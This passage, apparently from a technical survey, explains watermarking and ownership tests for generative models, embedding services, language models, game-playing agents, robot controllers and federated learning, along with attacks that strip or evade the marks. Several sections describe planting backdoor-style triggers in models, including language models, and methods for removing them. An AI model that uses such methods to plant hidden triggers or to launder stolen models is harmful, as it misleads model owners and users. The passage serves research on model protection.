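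Many generators also use random numbers, so the same prompt can give a different result each time. If an altered copy still produces the planted picture in 30% of tries, the owner has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in nine tries. Each try also gives an unmarked model another chance to match by chance, so the owner should fix the number of tries in advance and set the threshold accordingly. Nine matches on one prompt are weaker evidence than matches on nine different prompts, because matches on the same prompt are not independent.

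### A logo stamped on a generated picture

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. In the simplest form, the trained generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture.

Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, put the trigger in the list of random numbers that the generator turns into a picture. The list has 128 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and the owner replaces five of them, in secret positions, with −10. A bell curve almost never produces such a value, so ordinary use will not set off the watermark. The owner trains the generator to respond to the altered list by producing the original list's picture with the owner's logo pasted on it.

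To embed the mark, the owner adds this term to the generator's training objective:

λ · [1 − SSIM(G(x*), y*)]

Here G(x*) is the picture made from the trigger, y* is the picture with the logo, and λ sets the strength of the mark. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. When Ong and colleagues replaced the five numbers with 0, an ordinary input value, the generator could not separate triggers from normal inputs. It failed to learn the logo, and its ordinary pictures were also badly degraded.

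The researchers also marked two GANs that take a picture as input. One enlarges photographs, and the other turns labelled street plans into realistic street scenes. The trigger for both is a patch of random noise pasted on the input. The table gives the similarity between the logo in the output and the real logo.

| Generator | Before any attack | After fine-tuning | After an attacker adds a second mark |
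|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from random numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Enlarged photographs | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Street scenes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Ong and colleagues consider the logo unmistakable when its score is above 0.75. Fine-tuning never brought the score below that level, but adding a second mark did in all three generators. The owner can then use a separate signature, stored in the signs of certain weights, which survived both attacks with no bit errors but can only be read with access to the weights.

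The 0.75 threshold is based on how recognisable the logo looks at different scores, so its false-positive rate is unknown. Access may be a harder problem for the first generator, because a service that draws its own random numbers gives the owner no way to send the trigger. Services that enlarge or convert pictures have to accept customers' uploads, so the owner can upload the trigger.

### A secret prompt for a diffusion model

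A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. In text-to-image models, a written prompt guides these steps. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model, to return a chosen picture for the prompt "[V]". As the chosen picture, they tried a QR code, two photographs and an image containing words.

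Leaving out a weighting factor, their training objective is

average of ‖D(αx̃ + σε, c̃) − x̃‖² + λ · Σ|θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|

The model D receives the trigger prompt c̃ and the planted picture x̃ mixed with random noise ε, and has to recover the clean picture. α and σ set how much picture and noise the mixture contains. The second term penalises any change in a weight θᵢ from its original value θ̂ᵢ.

Without the penalty, the model learned the QR code but gradually lost the ability to draw anything else in detail. It kept that ability when the penalty was too strong, but no phone could scan the code it drew. Setting λ to 0.001 gave a scannable code and good ordinary pictures. When the trigger included common words, as in "a photo of [V]", the planted picture interfered with other prompts containing those words.

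The procedure took 15 minutes on four graphics processors and needed none of the original training data. An owner could therefore identify each customer's copy by planting a different picture in it. *Watermarking Diffusion Model* (2023) describes a related scheme in which the owner inserts a rare word, such as "ikun", into an ordinary prompt.

Some diffusion models take no prompt, so there is nothing to use as a trigger. For these, Zhao and colleagues hid a bit string in every training picture and trained the model from scratch on the marked pictures. A separate decoder could read 64 bits from any generated picture with 99.9% accuracy. Longer strings made the pictures worse, especially at low resolution.

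*Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) combines a trigger word with a readable message hidden in the picture. Its vocabulary contains the trigger and 16 watermark words, and the words in the prompt determine the message. An owner could draw a fresh random message for each query, so that the chance rate is known: each bit recovered from an unmarked model's picture should match independently with probability 1/2.

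### Cert-LAS, a certified mark without a trigger

*Cert-LAS* begins with two weaknesses of secret prompts. First, a service can notice them. Its researchers used GPT-2 to flag words that fit badly in a prompt, and the triggers of Zhao and colleagues and of SleeperMark, a newer scheme, both scored about 96% on their suspicion scale. Second, a thief can damage the mark by changing the weights in a well-chosen direction. For SleeperMark, a random change had to be about 30 times as large as a chosen one to noticeably damage the mark.

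Cert-LAS relies on a private classifier rather than a secret prompt. The owner sends the prompt "a photo of a cat", gets an ordinary-looking cat, and runs the image through the classifier, which has a slight, planted tendency to label it a dog.

The classifier is itself a diffusion model. To classify a picture, it adds random noise η to the picture and predicts that noise twice, once with the prompt "a photo of a cat" and once with "a photo of a dog". The prompt that gives the smaller error E wins, and the two errors also give a probability:

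p(dog) = exp(−E_dog) / [exp(−E_cat) + exp(−E_dog)]

The owner embeds and checks the mark in five steps:

1. Fine-tune the generator briefly on ordinary data and record how far each layer's weights move.
2. Assign each layer an amount of random noise in proportion to that movement.
3. Train the generator, with this noise added to its weights, until the classifier gives its cat pictures a 55% probability of being dogs. A second training term keeps the pictures close to the original model's.
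4. In a dispute, obtain the suspect model's weights, make many noisy copies, and count how often the classifier calls their cat pictures dogs.
5. Do the same with an unmarked model and test whether the suspect's share is significantly higher.

As written, the paper's formula for step 4 counts pictures that match their own prompt. But the paper's results make sense only if the formula counts pictures that show the planted mistake, because the share is 12.5% for the unmarked reference model and close to 100% for the marked one.

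The second step gives Cert-LAS its name, "layer-adaptive smoothing". If layer l has d_l weights and moves s_l times as far per weight as the average layer, its noise level is

σ_l = σ · s_l · √(Σ d_j / Σ d_j s_j²)

where σ is the overall level, 0.01 by default. Take two layers of equal size, one moving three times as far as the other, so that s is 1.5 and 0.5. They receive noise of 0.0134 and 0.0045. The total amount of noise stays the same as if both had received 0.01, but more of it goes where fine-tuning does most of its work. The ranking of layers was similar across six datasets, so the owner can measure it on one dataset and expect it to hold for a thief's.

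The certificate extends the argument that Bansal and colleagues used for classifiers. It measures a thief's change to the weights in units of each layer's noise:

r = √(Σ ‖δ_l‖² / σ_l²)

where δ_l is the change in layer l. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies have at least 90% of their cat pictures classified as dogs. By the same formula as for classifiers, at least 80% of the copies still do after any change of size 1.48, so the average share of planted mistakes is at least 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The threshold in the researchers' tests was 42.6%, so the test would still succeed. The full theorem adds up such bounds for many levels instead of the single 90% used here.

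The certified radius on Stable Diffusion was 1.48, compared with 0.81 when every layer received equal noise. The certified region is still small. For a layer with the average noise of 0.01, a radius of 1.48 allows the weights to move a total of about 0.015. The strongest attack in the paper moved the weights by 0.8, more than 50 times as far. The mark survived that attack in experiments, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

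The next table shows how often each scheme detected its own mark in a generated picture, at a nominal false-positive rate of one in a million. DreamBooth is a popular way to teach a generator a new subject from a few photographs. The last two columns cover attacks aimed at the specific mark being tested.

| Scheme | No change | DreamBooth, 1,000 steps | Fine-tuning on faces, 2,000 steps | Targeted change of 0.2 | Targeted change of 0.8 |
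|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.9% | 20.9% | 0% | 78.1% | 0% |
| SleeperMark | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Cert-LAS, by query | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cert-LAS, with weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

Zhao and colleagues described their mark as robust to DreamBooth, so outside testers again found less persistence than the designers did. Cert-LAS does very well when the judge has the weights. With black-box access, it survives ordinary fine-tuning but fails completely against the smallest targeted attack, which both older schemes withstood better. The attacker in that test trained the generator against the owner's classifier. That classifier is by default an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone can download, so an owner who wants secrecy should choose a less obvious model.

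The stricter, label-based test behind the certificate also did worse than the table suggests, confirming ownership in about 67% of trials after the 0.8 attack.

The one-in-a-million rate is also somewhat doubtful. The test behind it compares the classifier's confidence on pictures from the suspect and from an unmarked model, and counts how often the suspect's picture looks more like a dog. It assumes that an innocent suspect is equally likely to score higher or lower, but two unrelated generators may draw cats in consistently different styles. In the researchers' false-positive check, which used the label-based test, the classifier labelled 31.2% of the cats from SDXL, an unmarked generator, as dogs, compared with 12.5% for the reference model. SDXL and the ten other unmarked models stayed below the 42.6% threshold, but the more sensitive confidence-based test could well have reported a difference.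 Eleven models are also far too few to establish a rate of one in a million.

### Encoders whose future task the owner does not know

An encoder turns a picture or a text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Self-supervised learning trains encoders on unlabelled data. *SSLGuard* (2022), which presents itself as the first watermark for such encoders, cites a result that shows why they are valuable. A classifier built on an encoder trained with unlabelled ImageNet photographs, and then given only 1% of the labels, had the right class among its top five guesses 85.8% of the time. An older network did worse with 100 times as many labels.

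A thief can adapt a stolen encoder to almost any task by adding a new output layer. The owner doesn't know in advance which classes that layer will have, so they can't choose labels for the trigger inputs and have to put the watermark in the embeddings instead.

SSLGuard pairs the encoder with a secret decoder, which turns the embeddings of trigger inputs into a secret vector. If a suspect service returns embeddings, the owner can decode them and measure the cosine similarity between the result and the secret vector. Two random vectors in 128 dimensions rarely have a cosine similarity more than 0.2 from zero, so a similarity of 0.5 would be very unlikely by chance. But embeddings from a real encoder are not random, so the owner should run the decoder on unmarked encoders before relying on that calculation.

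If the thief's service returns only class names, the owner can't use a decoder. *SSL-WM* (2022) handles this case by training the encoder to place all marked inputs in the same small region of embedding space. Any classifier the thief adds will then tend to give them all the same label. The owner can't predict that label but can check whether the marked inputs share one. For example, the owner might submit 100 photographs of different subjects, each with and without the secret pattern, and find that the clean versions receive ten different labels while 90 of the marked versions receive the same label.

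As with any shared pattern, the owner has to check that unmarked encoders don't react the same way. The number of classes also matters, because if the thief's classifier only distinguishes healthy from diseased tissue, half the clean pictures may already get the same label as the marked ones.

The cluster survives if the thief trains only a new output layer, because the encoder doesn't change. Fine-tuning the whole encoder can scatter the cluster, although ArmSSL's paired test still worked after such fine-tuning.

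### Services that sell embeddings

Some companies sell access to embeddings of customers' texts, which customers use for search or classification. A thief can collect many of these embeddings and train a copy on them. This is model extraction, and a mark that ordinary queries never reveal would not carry over. *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023) therefore puts the mark in answers that paying customers receive. Its scheme, EmbMarker, chooses a set of trigger words and a secret target embedding t. Whenever a text contains trigger words, the service mixes the target into the true embedding e:

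marked embedding = [(1 − λ)e + λt], rescaled to length 1

The share λ grows with the number of trigger words, up to a set maximum. If the true embedding is at right angles to t and λ is 0.2, the mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with t. A thief's model trained on these mixed embeddings learns to produce the same shift toward t. To test a suspect model, the owner submits texts full of trigger words and texts without any, and checks whether the embeddings of the first group lie closer to t.

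The trigger words must appear often enough in the thief's data to teach the copied model the watermark, but rarely enough that most customers' embeddings stay accurate. The EmbMarker researchers found that the best trigger words depend on the texts the thief submits, which the owner can't know beforehand. They also found that the watermark grows steadily with each extra trigger word in a text, though they would have preferred it to stay invisible until the text contained the full number of them.

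Later researchers broke the scheme. *WARDEN* (2024) presents an attack, reports that any system using EmbMarker is vulnerable to it, and replaces the single target with several secret directions. *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (2024) exploits a more basic feature, which is that the target stays the same whatever the text means. If an attacker changes a text enough to turn its true embedding by 180 degrees, the marked embedding in the example above turns by only about 152 degrees, because the target mixed into it hasn't moved. The attacker can therefore find the marked embeddings by looking for those that move too little, and discard them before training the copy.

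Newer designs try to remove this fixed component or make it harder to isolate. WET, another scheme from 2024, changes every embedding instead of relying on trigger words. *From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li et al., 2025) adapts the watermark to the meaning of the text. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang et al., 2026) confines the watermark to chosen parts of the embedding space.

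### Language models, from planted replies to marked reasoning

For a language model, the most direct equivalent of a trigger set is a set of secret phrases, each paired with a planted reply. The owner fine-tunes the model on these pairs along with ordinary text, then sends the phrases to a suspect service. Long replies make accidental matches very unlikely. If an unmarked model had one chance in 100 of choosing each word correctly, it would produce a planted ten-word reply once in 10²⁰ tries. With a short reply, such as the "Yes" in Hot-Swap MarkBoard, the owner needs several triggers and a measurement of how often unmarked models give that reply by chance.

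The best-known example for text generators is Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains the model to give a fixed response to an instruction containing a private key. The model's owner can either retrain the whole model or change only the embeddings of the key's words. A service running the model can filter out strange phrases, just as it can filter out odd trigger images.

In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) move the mark into the *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. They argue that the answer has too little room for a mark. Across three models and four sets of questions, 26.5% of the words and symbols in final answers were critical, compared with 0.2% in the reasoning. A word or symbol counted as critical if removing it made the right answer much less likely.

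Their scheme, BiCoT, needs no secret phrase. In mathematical reasoning, the digits have the most influence on the final answer, so BiCoT ties the mark to them. The owner picks a secret direction v inside the model and trains it to reduce the average, over all the tokens in a chain of reasoning, of

- ‖h − v‖² if the token is a digit;
- (h · v)² if it is anything else.

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, scaled to length 1. The first quantity pulls digits toward the secret direction v, and the second keeps other tokens at right angles to it. Further terms preserve the model's performance and keep its predictions close to the original's. After training, the median cosine similarity with v was 0.98 at digits and 0.96 at the token right after a digit, where some of the signal carries over. It was 0.11 two tokens after a digit and about zero beyond that.

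An outsider can't see h, but it affects the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The owner sends ordinary maths questions and records the probabilities that the service reports for 130 common "sentinel" tokens. Fine-tuning or compression may have shifted all of these, so the owner subtracts the median shift, then tests whether the remaining differences follow the pattern that v should produce.

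On four unaltered models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the test detected every marked model's responses at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. SEAL, which edits the model's stored knowledge, did equally well. iSeal, a recent scheme with encrypted triggers, detected between 9% and 98%, and Instructional Fingerprinting detected nothing. Since no one had attacked the models, this last result suggests that the Instructional Fingerprinting mark was not embedded or read properly in the comparison, so the result is poor evidence against planted replies in general.

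BiCoT's detection rate was 94.6% after rounding the weights to eight bits and 98.5% when the service blocked the model from writing digits. It was at least 99.5% after fine-tuning, but those tests were extremely mild. Full fine-tuning lasted ten steps and used at most 80 examples, and the lighter version lasted 15 steps. The merging test added random noise to the weights instead of merging them with another model's. Lu and colleagues didn't test distillation, the attack that matters most for a model behind a paid service.

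The effect on quality is also uncertain. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.2% to 72.4%. Changes on 14 other benchmarks ranged from a loss of 5.4 percentage points on judging whether sentences are grammatical to a gain of 6.1 on recognising paraphrases. None of the 15 benchmarks tests multi-step arithmetic, the task in which the mark operates.

The largest obstacle is access, because the test needs the probabilities of the 40 most likely next tokens at each step. In their own survey, Lu and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek return at most 20, and Alibaba's service for its Qwen models returns at most five. A thief could prevent the test by returning only text or hiding the model's reasoning. A planted reply is easier to filter, but the owner can check for it on any service that returns text.

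## Game-playing agents and robot controllers

A classifier handles each picture separately, so an owner can send 100 triggers and count the matches. An agent that plays a game or controls a robot makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes what it sees next. Its *policy* is the rule, usually computed by a neural network, that turns the current *state* (what the agent observes) into an action. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, rewarding actions that help with the task. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task.

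The early experiments used Cart-Pole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right.

### Why one odd action is weak evidence

When only two actions are available, an independent agent will often match a planted action by luck. Many policies also choose actions randomly, with set probabilities. In a given state, an agent might push left 70% of the time and right 30%, so a single push is weak evidence of which policy produced it. An unexpected action also isn't necessarily a mistake. Tekgul and Asokan (2023) point out in *FLARE* that a state has no single correct action, and two good agents may act differently in it.

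It is also hard to send an agent a list of unrelated triggers, because its actions determine which state comes next. The owner would have to build an unusual test environment, which a suspicious operator might recognise. In a working system, one wrong action could cause a crash before the owner sends the second trigger.

*FLARE* tests whether an agent is a stolen copy without planting a watermark in the original. During a game, the tester adds one fixed, faint pattern to everything the agent sees, for a time short enough that the agent can still finish its task. The tester then compares the agent's actions with the original agent's in the same altered states. On two Atari games, stolen copies agreed with the original 100% of the time, and the test flagged no independent agents.

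### A loop in a secret environment

The first watermark for such agents came from Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained an agent on Cart-Pole and on a second, secret environment made of states that cannot occur in the real task. Ordinary Cart-Pole ends an episode when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. The secret states lie well outside those limits, with both speeds set to zero:

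| Secret state | Cart position | Pole angle | Planted action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −25° | right | 2 |
| 2 | −5 | 25° | left | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | −25° | right | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 25° | left | 1 |

The planted action earns a reward of +1 and leads to the next state in the loop. The other action earns −1 and ends the episode. Training maximises the usual objective, the expected sum of discounted rewards

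E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ = 0.99

except that the agent switches to the secret environment for one episode every ten episodes. It therefore learns both tasks with the same network.

The owner tests a suspect agent by running it in the secret environment and averaging its total reward over many episodes. The marked agent scored the maximum of 500 on both Cart-Pole and the secret loop. Three unmarked agents, each trained with a different method, also scored 500 on Cart-Pole but only 1.4 to 2.81 on the loop. An agent that chose actions at random would average about zero on the loop.

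The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 500 correct steps repeat only four choices. The marked agent was a DQN, which always takes the action it rates highest, so it makes the same four choices on every trip round the loop. An independent DQN that happened to make those choices would also score 500. If the owner had drawn the four planted actions at random, the chance of that would be 1 in 16. With a loop of 20 randomly drawn actions, it would be about one in a million.

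Agents that act randomly have the opposite problem, because one wrong action ends the episode. An agent that takes the planted action 99% of the time would complete all 500 steps in fewer than 1% of episodes. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) reported this effect in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, after putting the same kind of mark in three types of agent. The DQN scored higher in the secret environment than the two types that choose actions at random.

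They also showed how to steal an agent without its mark. They recorded the marked agents playing ordinary Cart-Pole and trained new agents to imitate them. The copies did as well as the originals on the real task but did not follow the planted sequence. The recordings contained nothing about the secret states, just as ordinary use of an image classifier reveals nothing about its out-of-distribution triggers.

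### Planting choices where any action is safe

Much of the same team then moved the mark into the real environment. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, objected that an operator could easily recognise a separate test environment and falsify the agent's actions there. Their own scheme looks for *damage-free* states, in which the agent has no strong preference and can still finish the task well after taking any other action. The owner does the following:

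1. Run an unmarked agent from random starting points. At each state, try every action other than its favourite and check that the episode still reaches a minimum score.
2. Keep sequences made up entirely of states that pass.
3. Pick a different action at random for each state in a sequence, and train the agent with an extra reward η for taking it.
4. Record the trained agent's action probabilities along each sequence. These probabilities are the watermark.

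In step 3, the reward for action a in state s becomes

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + η if s is a chosen state and a is its planted action, and r(s, a) otherwise

For agents that act randomly, the training loss at each state is the cross-entropy between the agent's action probabilities and the action taken, multiplied by the discounted total of these rewards from that point on. For a DQN, the loss is the squared error in the agent's estimate of that total. In Cart-Pole, η was 10, and the owner changed only every second action because reversing consecutive actions made the system fragile.

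The test compares the recorded probabilities p with the suspect's probabilities p′ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D = average over sequences of Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) · log[pᵢ(a) / pᵢ′(a)]

Here i runs over the states in a sequence and a over the actions. The suspect counts as a copy if D is at most 0.5. Suppose the marked agent pushes left 70% of the time at each of six states. A copy that has drifted to 65% has a D of about 0.03, so the test identifies it as a copy. An independent agent that pushes left 40% of the time has a D of about 1.1, so the test does not count it as one.

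Chen and colleagues tested 20 marked agents and 120 unmarked ones on Cart-Pole, and 20 marked and 80 unmarked on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The LunarLander agents were all DQNs.

| Result | Cart-Pole, marked from scratch | Cart-Pole, marked later | LunarLander, marked from scratch | LunarLander, marked later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agents detected | 96.7% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
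| Unmarked agents wrongly flagged | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Detected after fine-tuning | 95% | 83% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Detected after rounding weights to 16 bits | 91.5% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 95.8% |

Marks trained in from the start survived fine-tuning better than marks added later, as they did in Adi and colleagues' image classifiers. The marked agents' average scores were just above the threshold for solving each task. On Cart-Pole, for example, the average was 197.6 and the threshold is 195.

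The test flags about one innocent Cart-Pole agent in 20, which is too many for a positive result alone to support an accusation. Estimating the probabilities also took 10,000 actions at each state. An owner can do that in a simulator that restarts from any chosen state, but could hardly do it with a physical robot.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether imitation removes the mark, arguing that distillation needs too much data and computing power to be practical. This argument is hard to accept because the same team had copied marked Cart-Pole agents the year before. Imitation might carry over some of this mark, since the chosen states can occur in ordinary play, but an experiment is needed to measure how much.

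### GuardVLA

More recent robot controllers are often *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Given "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet", such a model repeatedly outputs seven numbers that move and rotate a robot arm and control its gripper. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardVLA as the first backdoor-based ownership test for these models.

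The owner chooses a secret six-bit message, 010101 in the experiments. A ready-made network hides the message in every training image x as a faint pattern E(m, x), and the owner fine-tunes the model on the altered images with the *correct* actions:

minimise the average of L(M(x + E(m, x), instruction), correct action)

The pattern leaves a trace in how the model processes images, and the owner trains a detector to find that trace. No image in this training teaches the robot to do anything wrong. GuardVLA is therefore quite different from a trigger set, although its designers call it a backdoor.

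Training the detector takes two more models. One learns the same tasks from unaltered images, and the other from images with random messages other than the secret one. The detector has two parts. The first is a new *projector*, the component that converts visual features into a form the language model can process. The second is a classifier that replaces the part of the model that produces actions. Together they learn to output 1 for the marked model and 0 for the other two. An extra training term separates the projector's outputs:

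max(0, d(clean, random) − d(clean, marked) + 0.5)

where d is the distance between two models' outputs after scaling them to length 1. This term pushes the marked model away from the clean one while keeping the clean and random-message models close together.

To inspect a suspect model, the owner first checks that it still performs its task. The owner then swaps in the new projector and classifier, shows the model ordinary scenes, and averages the classifier's output. The owner doesn't need the secret image pattern at this stage.

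This requires the suspect model's operator to let the owner connect new parts inside the model, though the owner doesn't have to see all the weights. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method is for authorised audits and doesn't work with pure black-box access, where the owner can only query the model. A thief would have no reason to allow such an audit unless a court or a contract required it, and might connect the owner's parts to a different model.

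All the tests took place in LIBERO, a simulator of robot-arm tasks. Across three models and four groups of tasks, marking changed the success rate by between −2.8 and +3.6 percentage points. The detector's average confidence was at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for the others. Its confidence stayed close to 100% when the researchers fine-tuned a marked model for a different group of tasks or retrained it to use one camera view instead of two.

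They also tried to suppress the mark in one of the models:

| Change to the marked model | Task success | Detector's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 100% |
| Rounding weights to four bits | 86.4% | 100% |
| Distillation | 93.2% | 100% |
| Training against the detector | 86.6% | 100% |

The four-bit result is encouraging because the mark survived a change that noticeably harmed the robot's performance. The distillation test was much milder than its name suggests, because the student began as an exact copy of the marked model, mark included, and trained for only 400 steps. Training a fresh model on the robot's recorded actions, as a thief might, would be a harder test.

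In the third attack, the thief had the owner's projector and classifier and trained the model for up to 1,500 steps to lower the classifier's output. But this goal had only a hundredth of the weight of the robot's task in the training objective, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a higher weight.

The owner sets the detector's threshold from readings of only two unmarked models, which give little indication of how a third would score. This danger appeared in one of the researchers' own tests, where a classifier trained without the new projector gave 98% confidence that an official, unmarked model was marked. Adding the projector reduced this to 0.01%. Preparation also takes a lot of computation, with each of the three fine-tuning runs using about 228 GPU-hours.

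### Keeping the trigger from moving the robot

A planted response that fires while a robot is working could make the robot break something or injure someone. Triggering the response may not require tampering with the robot's sensors. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) studied backdoors in games between several agents, where an attacker may be able to trigger a backdoor without directly altering what the agent observes.

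Behzadan and Hsu reduce the risk of accidental triggering by using states that normal operation can't produce, though a faulty sensor might still report an impossible position. The long sequence adds no protection, because the agent chooses each action from the current state alone, so any one of the four secret states triggers its planted action. Behzadan and Hsu warn that an attacker could use the method to make a self-driving car act dangerously, and suggest that an owner could use it to plant a command that stops an agent.

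The temporal watermark's planted actions may occur in normal use, so the method is designed to place them in damage-free states, where they do no harm. But the search for these states tests one changed action at a time, while the finished mark changes several in a sequence, which could be unsafe even if each change is safe alone. A good score in a simulator also doesn't rule out physical damage, and a task such as driving in heavy traffic may offer few moments when every action is acceptable.

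GuardVLA separates the test from normal operation more thoroughly. The working robot uses its original projector, so it has no planted action that a camera image could set off, and the test produces a probability instead of a movement. A second version makes the arm follow a distinctive path, but only after the owner has swapped both the projector and the part that produces actions. This path is easier to show to a judge than a probability. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents. It keeps the ownership test in a separate branch that runs only after a cryptographic check, so normal tasks proceed unchanged. As with the signature checker for image classifiers, a thief might be able to delete that branch.

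Other designs have no trigger. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) uses a secret key to generate the random variation that many robot policies add to their movements. Each action keeps its usual probabilities, but the movements over time contain a faint signal in a secret range of frequencies. The researchers detected this signal in a real wheeled robot from 50-second motion-capture recordings, and in simulated robots from video. The method doesn't work on a policy without random variation.

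A signal confined to a narrow range of frequencies may be easy to filter out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, added a simple wave of this kind to the actions of two robot models. Filtering out its frequencies cut detection from 82% to 17% in one and from 95% to 18% in the other, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their own scheme instead hides the key in the random numbers from which the model generates its actions. Sixteen recorded runs were enough to detect the mark every time at the same nominal false-positive rate, but detection fell to chance in new models trained to imitate the marked ones. The scheme also assumes that the thief can't replace the component that supplies the random numbers, but someone who has stolen the weights can supply their own numbers.

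## Marks planted while many parties train one model

Federated learning lets many parties train one model without sharing their data. Google has used it to improve keyboard suggestions on people's phones, and banks in different regions could use it to train a joint financial model. A central server coordinates the parties, called clients, in repeated rounds. As Li, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning*, describe the process, the server sends the current model to a selection of clients, each client trains it on its own data and returns the new weights, and the server combines them. The usual method is a weighted average:

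W = Σ (n_k / n) · W_k

Here W_k denotes the weights from client k, n_k is the number of examples that client holds, and n is the total number of examples across all participating clients.

When many parties train one model, no party holds all the data, so none can mix triggers into the whole training set. Every selected client receives a complete working model each round and can copy it before training ends. Averaging the clients' updates also dilutes a mark. If ten clients hold equal amounts of data and one plants a trigger set, only a tenth of its change to the weights reaches the shared model. Several parties may also want a mark, including the company that runs the project and the clients that supply the data.

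### Marking at the server

*WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) presented the first watermark for federated models. It assumed a single owner, a trusted server and clients who might steal the model. Planting the mark only before training did not work, because trigger recall fell to about 27% on handwritten digits and 15% on CIFAR-10 by the last round. Planting it only at the end leaves the previous round's model unmarked, and that model is almost as accurate as the final one.

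WAFFLE therefore renews the mark in every round:

1. Before the first round, the server trains the untrained model on the trigger set until it gives every planted answer.
2. The server sends the model to some of the clients, who train it on their own data as usual.
3. The server averages their models.
4. It retrains the average on the trigger set alone until recall reaches a chosen level, or for at most 100 passes.
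5. It sends out the marked model and repeats steps 2 to 4.

The server has no ordinary photographs, so it generates its triggers by making 100 pictures of random noise and adding one of ten coloured patterns to each. Each pattern has its own class, so ten pictures share each label. A later review, *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025), describes this method as the baseline for many server-side schemes.

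Tekgul and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with ten participating in each round. Average recall over four trigger designs was at least 98.5% in the final round. With noise-pattern triggers, accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points on digits and 0.7 on CIFAR-10, and the retraining added about 3% to the computation. They chose a CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation, which relies on averages from training data, so their results may not carry over to networks that use it.

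The ownership test requires 47 matches out of 100, which is meant to keep the chance of an accidental match below 2⁻⁶⁴. That calculation treats the triggers as independent, but a model trained separately could easily put all ten pictures with the same pattern into one class. It would then pass by matching just five of the ten patterns. If it assigned a different class to each pattern, it would match at least five by luck about once in 270 tries. It would match all ten about once in 3.6 million tries, so an untouched copy is still strong evidence of ownership, but a copy that barely passes is not.

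A thief who wants to remove the mark needs data, and each client has little, only 500 photographs in the case of CIFAR-10. After one client fine-tuned the model for 100 passes, it still gave at least 96% of the planted answers in the reported tests. Tekgul and colleagues estimate that half of the clients would have to pool their data to remove the mark by fine-tuning, and 40% to remove it by pruning. A stronger attack, which reconstructs the patterns and trains the model to ignore them, needed only 10% of the clients on CIFAR-10, but the attackers had to know that each class had its own pattern.

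Filtering out the owner's queries can be easier. When every client had a representative sample of photographs, a single client could build a detector that caught 64% of the triggers, leaving 36, too few to pass the test. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of ordinary queries. When clients held uneven mixtures of classes, as real clients often do, one client's detector wrongly flagged 53% of ordinary queries. WAFFLE's protection against filtering therefore depends on the thief not having representative data.

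### A mark for every client

A server-side mark proves nothing for an individual client that wants credit for its contribution. Li, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FedIPR*, let each client plant a private trigger set, a secret string of bits in the weights, or both. In each round, client k trains the shared model to reduce

L_k = (error on its own data) + α_k · (error on its triggers) + β_k · (penalty for wrong bits)

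A client that doesn't want one of the marks sets its α_k or β_k to zero. The triggers are adversarial examples, which the client never has to show the server or other clients. Averaging dilutes each client's change, but the client can plant its answers again whenever the server selects it.

Many trigger sets can coexist in one model. When 5, 10 or 20 clients each planted 50 to 300 triggers, for a total of up to 6,000, average recall stayed between 97.6% and 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 20 clients planting 100 triggers each, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on both datasets.

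Strings in the weights run out of room sooner. Each bit requires a particular weighted sum of the model's numbers to be positive or negative, and two clients can demand opposite signs for the same sum. Li and colleagues prove that K clients can each store N bits without conflict if KN is no larger than M, the number of adjustable values available, provided their secret keys are suitably independent. Beyond that point, some setting of the weights still gets at least this share of the bits right:

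(KN + M) / (2KN)

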